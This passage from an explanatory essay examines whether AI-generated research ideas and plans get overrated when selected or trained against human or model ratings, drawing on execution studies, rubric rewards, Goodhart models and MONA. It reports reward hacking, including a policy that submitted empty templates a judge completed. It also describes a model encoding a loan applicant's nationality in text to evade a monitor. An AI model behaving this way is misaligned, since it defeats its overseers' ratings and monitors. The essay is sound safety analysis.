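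In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), the same team then paid 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas. Each researcher chose preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without being told whether a human or an AI wrote it. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper about the results. Another 58 reviewers, who also didn't know which ideas came from AI, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects.

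| Average rating, 1–10 | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after | p-value for the difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | 0.025 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 0.001 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 0.003 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 0.004 |

The AI ideas lost between 1.0 and 2.0 points on every measure. The human ideas barely changed, except that their overall rating fell by 0.6. After execution, the human ideas scored higher on all four measures, but none of those differences was statistically significant when each idea counted once. This is good evidence that the AI ideas lost their lead, but only weak evidence that they were worse than the human ideas.

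Reviewers of the written proposals often assumed that the method would work. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper." Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether it had worked. They also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs, which the earlier reviewers had almost entirely overlooked. For six of the AI ideas, the researchers replaced the proposed human evaluations with automatic scoring, but excluding those six did not change the conclusions.

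Some of the fall in the AI ideas' scores could be regression to the mean. The executed AI ideas had averaged 5.38 overall on paper, while the top-ranked AI ideas in the 2024 study averaged 4.83. If the executed ideas came from that group and their first ratings were high by chance, that could account for up to about half a point of the 1.98-point fall. The remaining drop would still be much larger than the drop for the human ideas.

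The second set of ratings comes much closer to measuring correctness than the first, because the reviewers had seen experimental results. Both sets are still opinions, though, so even the second doesn't measure correctness in the strict sense used for mathematics answers.

Nobody had trained the model on reviewers' ratings. The only optimization was a mild form of best-of-N, in which the model wrote 4,000 ideas per topic, about 200 of them distinct, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked them. In a test on the study's own ideas, Claude agreed with the human reviewers 53.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so its ranking can hardly have tailored the ideas to their preferences. The study also had no unselected AI ideas for comparison. The two studies show that ratings on paper can mislead, and can overrate ideas from one source more than another, but not that optimization makes the ratings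 more misleading.

### How well raters pick the better proposal

Experts seem barely able to tell good proposals from bad ones when they judge ideas alone, so improving a proposal probably earns little extra approval from them. In the 2024 study, Si and colleagues used half of each idea's reviewers to predict whether the other half would place it near the top or the bottom, and were right 56.1% of the time. For finished papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences, the figures were 66% and 72%.

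People can do better with more effort. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a benchmark called *TASTE* by having experienced researchers compare AI safety proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores, then keeping only strongly held judgements. They estimate that people agree on 77% of the resulting pairs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60%. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so that result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

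Agreement between raters doesn't test their ratings against results. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six frontier models seven recent papers and had them propose small follow-up experiments, usually five at a time, and rank them. Two of the six then attempted all 415 experiments in new sessions, without seeing the rankings or which model had proposed each experiment, and three models audited the results. A model's top-ranked experiment was the auditors' top choice more often than a random pick would have been. But Kanke found no evidence that it was a better choice than the experiment the model had proposed first. The auditors were also language models, so this study, too, is only a partial test against real-world results.

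### A planner trained on rubric scores

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to write research plans without carrying any of them out. They began by having a language model read 6,872 machine-learning papers and extract from each a research goal, a reference solution and a *rubric* of ten requirements that a good plan should meet. Training then worked as follows:

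1. The policy, Qwen3-30B, saw only the goal and wrote a plan.
2. A frozen copy of the same model graded the plan with the rubric and the reference solution in front of it.
3. A requirement counted as met only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, which cover matters such as specificity, overlooked flaws and cost.
4. The reward was the share of requirements met, minus a penalty if the plan was longer than 750 words.

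The word limit was necessary because plans had grown much longer in early experiments. A longer plan touches on more requirements by chance, and LLM judges also tend to favour longer answers.

Unlike the judges in most experiments on training against a language model, this grader had a partial answer key, because its rubric came from completed research. Experts later rated 84% of the rubric's requirements as at least necessary for a good plan.

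Twenty-five experts compared plans from before and after training for 100 goals, with three experts to each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons and raised its average score from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The breakdown is less uniform:

| Criterion | How often experts preferred the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Meets the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Would lead to better results | 73.4% |
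| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clear to execute | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | 36.4% |

Experts found the trained model's plans more thorough but harder to carry out. As training went on, the training grader scored the plans as more efficient in cost and effort, while Claude 4 Sonnet scored them as less efficient. Claude is a stronger model that had helped select the rubrics but did not grade plans for the reward. The experts' judgment of feasibility supports Claude's scores. This is the clearest sign of reward hacking in the study, because it appears in the version that Goel and colleagues chose to present, and people noticed it.

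Broader over-optimization appeared later, after about 120 training steps, when the training grader's overall score kept rising but Claude's began to diverge from it. Plans from late in training contained more superfluous detail, which Goel and colleagues suspect was fooling the weaker grader. They used the version from step 100 for their main results. Developers of the most capable models would find this safeguard harder to copy because they would have no stronger grader.

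Goel and colleagues recorded which plans experts preferred but did not measure what the plans would have achieved. Even the 73.4% figure for better results is a forecast. Reviewers in the execution study made a similar forecast when they rated the expected effectiveness of AI ideas, and that rating fell by 1.88 points once there were results. Goel and colleagues compared two versions of one model, so the experts' preference could still be right if they overrated both versions equally, but training might have increased the overrating. The rubric came from real research, which is a reason to expect some improvement in the plans themselves, but the expert study can't separate that from better presentation.

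*Debate as Reward*, a 2026 paper on training a model to generate scientific ideas, describes a cruder failure. The policy learned to submit an empty template with phrases such as "your answer here". The judge, which had the abstract of a real paper for reference, filled in the missing idea itself and gave full marks. The average reward stayed near zero for six passes through the data and was close to its maximum by the eleventh. The researchers found the exploit by reading highly rated samples, and changed the judge. This was reward hacking that involved no persuasion of people, since no human reader would have been fooled by an empty template.

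### Optimizing for a judge, then checking the claims

*Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (Yang and Shi, 2026) comes closest to the full experiment. It avoids the need for execution by using hypotheses that can be checked against NAS-Bench-201 and HPOBench, tables that record how well every model in a fixed family performed after training. Each hypothesis predicts that some change to a model helps more, or less, when a given condition holds.

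Yang and Shi had Claude Opus repeatedly rewrite the workflow around the policy, including its instructions, the roles it played and the number of hypotheses it drafted, without training the policy itself. In one run, Opus revised the workflow to raise the score from a judge, also Claude Opus, which rated each set of hypotheses for novelty and quality. Yang and Shi then tested the resulting workflow with two Claude models and GPT-6 Astra. The judge's ratings rose on both benchmarks for all three models, and the share of true hypotheses fell by 46% to 68%. With Claude Sonnet on NAS-Bench-201, it fell from about 79% to 43%.

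The rewritten instructions had banned two kinds of hypothesis "because experts find them obvious", and those kinds were the most often true, so part of the loss came from a shift toward riskier hypotheses. That shift doesn't explain all of the loss on HPOBench, where judge-optimized hypotheses were true 35–43% of the time, compared with 80–96% for ordinary hypotheses of the same kind. On NAS-Bench-201, the ordinary workflow produced too few hypotheses of that kind to compare.

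Persuasive writing doesn't seem to be the main cause of the higher score. When Yang and Shi removed the sentence explaining each hypothesis, the judge still preferred the optimized sets in four of six comparisons, always because of novelty. GPT-6 Astra, acting as a second judge, also rated the optimized sets as more novel but gave them lower marks for quality, so its total score hardly changed. The first judge had been asked for surprise as well as quality, and the optimized sets were more surprising, so its higher score need not mean that it mistook more false hypotheses for true ones. The experiment is good evidence that a rating can rise while accuracy falls sharply, but weaker evidence that the judge became easier to fool. It also tested only one workflow from one optimization run.

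A second line of the study serves roughly as an oracle control. The optimizer was scored on the number of hypotheses that were true according to the tables but that other models had rated unlikely. One of two runs produced a workflow that drafted 30 hypotheses and kept 10. In fresh tests with Claude Sonnet on NAS-Bench-201, 83% of its hypotheses were true, compared with 79% for ordinary prompting, and they were true more often than a panel of other models predicted. Most of that gain came from about ten recurring hypotheses, and Yang and Shi picked out the workflow after the fact before confirming it. Still, the same kind of optimizer did not make hypotheses less accurate when its score depended on their being true.

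Novelty ratings look like a poor target elsewhere too. *HindSight* (2026) scored AI-generated ideas by how well they anticipated later published research, and found that ideas LLM judges rated as more novel tended to score lower. Original ideas that nobody else pursued score low on this measure, so some low-scoring ideas may have been good.

### Rewards that depend on results

Developers can keep a rating and make its value depend on what the plan achieves. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, trained a planner to write the reasoning for a coding or mathematics problem, which a second, frozen model used to produce the answer. The reward was

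$$R = 0.5\,V + 0.5\,q\,u$$

where $V$ scores the final answer, $q$ is a reward model's rating of the reasoning from 0 to 1, and $u$ is the change in the second model's success rate when it has the reasoning. An impressive plan that makes no difference earns nothing from its rating. If the plan lowers the success rate by 20 points, a rating of 0.9 costs the planner 0.09 and a rating of 0.3 costs it only 0.03, so looking good makes a harmful plan worse for the policy.

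Qwen2.5-7B trained with this reward averaged 54.9% on coding tests and 69.2% on mathematics, compared with 52.3% and 64.7% when trained on final answers alone. Two other models also improved. A rating can therefore add useful information when it is checked against results, at least on problems where a computer can easily verify those results.

Rewarding a model only for results also has a drawback. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) trained a model on the measured performance of its research ideas, without using a rater. The average idea improved, but the best idea in each round did not, because the model converged on two simple changes that worked reliably.

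## What carries over from rated answers to rated plans

Suppose an AI proposes several plans for a task. An evaluator reads the descriptions and estimates how highly well-informed people would rate each plan, and somebody carries out the plan with the highest estimate. This is best-of-N applied to plans instead of answers, so the experiments on answers are relevant if people who rate plans are in roughly the same position as the evaluators in those experiments.

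### Rating actions before anyone takes them

Paul Christiano proposed a scheme of this kind in 2014 and called the systems that follow it *approval-directed agents*. According to Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, such an agent picks the action that its human operator would rate highest "upon reflection". The operator rates the action itself, but a developer could instead reward an outcome, such as curing cancer, without knowing how the agent should achieve it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that, under fairly natural conditions, almost any outcome-based objective leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, because a safe one would require a prohibitive amount of information from the designer.

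Rating actions in advance restricts the agent to plans whose merits people can see, so it also excludes some good plans. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant.

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize the sum of its present and future rewards. Under MONA, the agent learns at each step from that step's reward alone:

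$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The agent therefore gains nothing from corrupting its future rewards. It can still gain by making the overseer's forecast too optimistic, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. They add that letting the agent explain its action before the overseer rates it can make such hacking more likely. An evaluator that rates plans from their descriptions sees only the agent's explanation.

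### How much value selection buys

To see what choosing the top-rated plan achieves, we can use a simple model in which plans' true values are normally distributed with variance 1. Each rating equals the plan's true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with variance $s^2$. The error includes anything that makes people overrate or underrate a plan, such as persuasive writing.

Ratings then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+s^2}$, and the highest of 16 ratings is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Gao and colleagues show that in such a model a high score divides between value and error in proportion to their variances. The winning plan's expected gains over an average plan are therefore

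$$\text{value} = \frac{1.77}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}, \qquad \text{error} = \frac{1.77\,s^2}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}$$

| Error, $s$ | How often ratings identify the better of two plans | Best of 16: value, error | Best of 1,000: value, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85% | 1.58, 0.39 | 2.90, 0.72 |
| 1 | 75% | 1.25, 1.25 | 2.29, 2.29 |
| 2 | 65% | 0.79, 3.16 | 1.45, 5.80 |

Selecting highly rated plans increases rating error more than plan value exactly when the error varies more than the value. This condition is easy to meet, since the error already varies much more than the value when raters identify the better of two plans 65% of the time.

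In this model, selecting the top-rated plan still helps when the rating error is large. With $s = 2$, the winner of 16 is 0.79 standard deviations better than an average plan, though it is rated 3.95 better. Whether the winner is worth carrying out depends on how good an average plan is. If the average plan is one standard deviation worse than doing nothing, the winner is probably also worse than doing nothing, despite its high rating.

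An evaluator who knows $s$ can correct the forecast by dividing the rating's lead over the average by $1+s^2$. The correction leaves the winner unchanged if every plan has the same $s$, but some plans are harder to judge than others. An ordinary plan with $s = 0.5$ and a rating of 2 has an expected value of 1.6, while an exotic one with $s = 2$ and a rating of 4 has an expected value of 0.8. Choosing by raw rating picks the exotic plan, and it tends to favour plans that people judge inaccurately. Estimating $s$ for each kind of plan requires a record of how earlier plans turned out.

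### When a few errors are enormous

More selection always raises true value in the normal model. Gao and colleagues saw true value fall when they optimized hard against a reward model, and inferred that independent, normally distributed noise could not fully explain the drop.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study *heavy-tailed* error, where the chance of an error larger than $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. They prove that if value is independent of error and has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected value of plans rated above a threshold returns to the average of all plans as the threshold rises. This happens because a plan with an extreme rating most likely has an extreme error, and the error is unrelated to the plan's value.

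A cruder example shows how this depends on the number of candidates. Suppose people rate 999 out of every 1,000 plans perfectly, but the remaining plan has such a misleading description that they rate it above any honestly described plan, even though it is on average no better than a plan picked at random.

| Candidates | Chance that a misleading plan wins | Expected value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
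| 16 | 1.6% | 1.74 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.00 |

The usual RLHF penalty for drifting from the starting model doesn't reliably help when the evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can then earn an arbitrarily high expected reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model. Such a policy behaves normally almost all the time but, on rare occasions, produces something the evaluator enormously overrates.

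The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails. For one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, the scores of 16,000 chatbot-written texts were approximately normally distributed, and a search for texts it overrated found none with an enormous score. The researchers could not search every possible text, and they studied scores for short passages, so the result is only weak evidence about how people rate plans.

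Light-tailed error also guarantees good results only if the error is independent of a plan's true value. Suppose raters judge excellent and terrible plans perfectly but make large errors on plans within one standard deviation of average. The highest ratings will then mostly go to mediocre plans, so the winner will tend to be at most one standard deviation better than average, no matter how many candidates the evaluator considers. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this general kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true scores fall.

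A ten-point scale would prevent any single rating from becoming enormous, but it would also make it hard for a rater to distinguish bad plans from disastrous ones. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this problem with a stock-trading agent, which has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one if its reward has a floor and a ceiling.

### Do plans meet the conditions that helped with answers?

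In the experiments on answers, evaluators were harder to mislead if they could check the facts. People rating a plan can check whether a supplier exists or run a piece of code, but they can't check what effects the plan will have. The reviewers of AI research ideas often assumed that the proposed method would work, and gave the ideas lower scores after seeing results.

These raters resemble the reward models in the 2024 QuALITY runs, which scored arguments about a story they could not see. Withholding the story was a flaw in a test of ordinary RLHF, but it is realistic for plans, because nobody can show raters a plan's consequences in advance. The QuALITY results may therefore be better evidence about rating plans than about the training they were meant to represent.

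One important difference between the two cases is how much the model knows. The 2024 policy usually could not see enough of the story to know the right answer, so it could do little except argue well. A capable planner may know much more than its raters about what a plan will do, and it could use that knowledge to find better plans or to write descriptions that avoid whatever would worry the raters. The consultancy experiments don't settle which it would do because, unlike the planner, consultants with assigned answers could not respond to the pressure by switching to the right one.

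A high share of good candidates also limits the damage, just as the approval gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. If raters accept 90% of good plans and 40% of bad ones, then 95% of the accepted plans are good when 90% of the proposals are good, but only 20% are when 10% of the proposals are good. Routine tasks, such as fixing a small bug, may be close to the first case. Ambitious tasks may be closer to the second, but this is hard to check because it would require carrying out plans that nobody selected. Even a high share of good candidates offers little protection against rare bad plans that are extremely convincing. In the example above, 99.9% of the candidates had honest descriptions, yet a misleading one won most of the time once there were 1,000 to choose from.

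In principle, a second copy of the planner can easily serve as an equally informed opponent and criticize each plan. On QuALITY, though, the opponent's advantage came largely from quotations that a tool could verify. A critic of a plan can point to existing evidence, such as a cost the description omits or a similar project that failed. If the dispute is about what will happen next, the critic has no passage to quote, and the judge has to choose between two forecasts. The two copies may also share a mistaken belief about the plan's consequences, and then neither will point it out.

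An evaluator who works out an answer before seeing the policy's is very hard to mislead, but this only works if the evaluator can solve the problem. The closest equivalent for plans is one of the ways Farquhar and colleagues suggest constructing approval. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and approves an action only if it would help them do so. Farquhar and colleagues consider this one of the safest options and also the most restrictive. A Go player overseeing AlphaGo this way would have rejected its surprising move.

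They expect that overseers will often do better by predicting how useful an action will be if the agent continues the task, because judging a plan is easier than producing one. This lets overseers approve plans they could not have made, but they lose the protection of having an independent answer to compare against. Raters could recover some of that protection by writing down what a good plan must achieve, and which risks would rule it out, before they read any proposal. That should work best for dangers people already know about.

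Plans therefore meet these conditions best on familiar tasks whose results people can predict, which is where plans are least needed. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. Splitting a plan into steps lets raters check some of its consequences before they approve the next step. This helps less if each step looks harmless but the steps together cause harm.

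### Could plans do better than this suggests?

A good plan may be easier to argue for than a bad one. In the model, each unit of value would then add more than one unit to the rating. If it adds two, the best of 16 plans with $s = 2$ gains 1.25 in value instead of 0.79. But the effect can also run the other way, as it did in consultancy. If each unit of value adds only half a unit, the gain drops to 0.43. Debate gives some reason to expect that truth has an advantage, though mostly on questions that a quotation could settle. No experiment described here measures this advantage for plans.

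Better evaluators would help more reliably. Reducing $s$ from 2 to 1 raises the value of the best of 16 candidates from 0.79 to 1.25. Reaching 1.25 with $s$ at 2 would take well over 100 candidates. Planners also might not cancel the gain from better evaluators. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one exploited the same reward model no more than the smaller one did. They caution that neither policy was capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that the trend may not hold for policies that are.

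Developers can also collect fresh ratings as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect by assuming that their curve for reinforcement learning applies unchanged in every round. If $d$ is the total distance that the policy moves and the developer retrains the reward model over $k$ equal rounds, the final true score rises by

$$\beta d \log k$$

The improvement comes entirely from the $\beta$ term, which the researchers associate mainly with outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. The loss from ordinary noise remains, and so does any mistake that the raters make every time, because people who misjudge a plan's consequences will misjudge them again in new ratings.

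Results can eventually correct such mistakes. *RLHS* (2025) proposes showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they give feedback, such as whether a product that a chatbot recommended met the customer's needs. If the simulation is accurate, training no longer rewards the chatbot for making customers too optimistic.

Farquhar and colleagues found that feedback from outcomes can also bring back the problem that MONA removes. In one experiment, a language model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, but not under MONA, the model learned to encode nationality in the rewritten text, for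 example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

The researchers then based approval on an outcome. A frozen model made the loan decision from each summary, and the result determined the reward for writing that summary. The encoding returned, this time through the summary's sentiment, which influenced the frozen model. The reward reinforced any method that produced good results, including one that no overseer had understood or approved.

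Farquhar and colleagues expect safety to decline as approval depends more on outcomes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) treats a steady decline as a conjecture that still needs testing at several levels of dependence. It also describes a dilemma for an overseer of scientific experiments, since rewarding statistically significant results encourages false discoveries, while rewarding only adherence to a preregistered plan may be too restrictive to allow any discoveries. For a plan that takes years or does irreversible harm, the correction may also come too late.

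Light selection is probably the easiest safeguard to apply. In the normal model, the best of 16 plans captures more than half the value gain of the best of 1,000, and in the example with misleading descriptions it is much safer. Aouad and colleagues offer a way to think about how much selection a given amount of feedback can support. In their model, the gain in true reward cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

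where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true reward, $K$ is the permitted divergence from the original policy, $M$ is the number of comparisons people have made, and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are candidates for the task at hand. They use $p$ as a rough measure of how well feedback carries over from one task to another.

With 10,000 human comparisons, the feedback can support a gain of up to 3.3 standard deviations if one response in 100 is a candidate for the new task, but only 0.6 if one in 100,000 is, however many candidates the evaluator considers. The model understates the possible gain on unfamiliar tasks because it assumes that ratings of one response carry no information about another, whereas real raters and reward models generalize. It still suggests selecting less strongly among novel plans, for which past feedback is least relevant, than among familiar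 ones.

Choosing from 16 candidates is light selection only if the planner has not already been optimized for approval. If developers trained it on ratings of earlier plans, that training has already shifted every candidate toward what raters like. A planner could also compare thousands of descriptions in its private reasoning and submit only 16. Limiting how many plans the evaluator sees would not prevent either.

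### Predicting what informed people would say

The scheme is based on the rating that well-informed people *would* give, which may differ from the one a hurried rater gives. This could considerably reduce errors caused by haste or missing background knowledge. For example, an evaluator that predicts what experts would conclude after a week of investigation might spot a flawed budget that most readers would miss.

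If an evaluator has only a plan's description and its own general knowledge, it must give the same estimate to two plans with identical descriptions, even if one would succeed and the other would cause a disaster. Informed people would rate the two plans differently because they would know something the description leaves out, and asking the evaluator to predict their ratings doesn't give it that knowledge.

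A careful evaluator could allow for this by asking how often plans with such descriptions turn out well. Suppose half of all plans are good, and a frank discussion of risks appears in 60% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Then 75% of the plans with such a discussion are good. If the planner learns that raters like these discussions and adds one to every plan, that figure falls to 50%. An evaluator that still uses 75% will overrate the plans. It can correct its estimate to 50%, but the discussion will no longer help it tell good plans from bad ones.

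Developers would also have to train the evaluator to predict idealized ratings, but the available examples come from real people. Unless those people investigated the plans thoroughly or saw the results, the evaluator will learn their mistakes along with their judgement. Predicting idealized ratings is therefore most useful when the evaluator can get evidence that the planner did not write, such as by testing part of the plan or consulting records of similar projects. If it can only read the description more carefully, the planner still controls most of the evidence.
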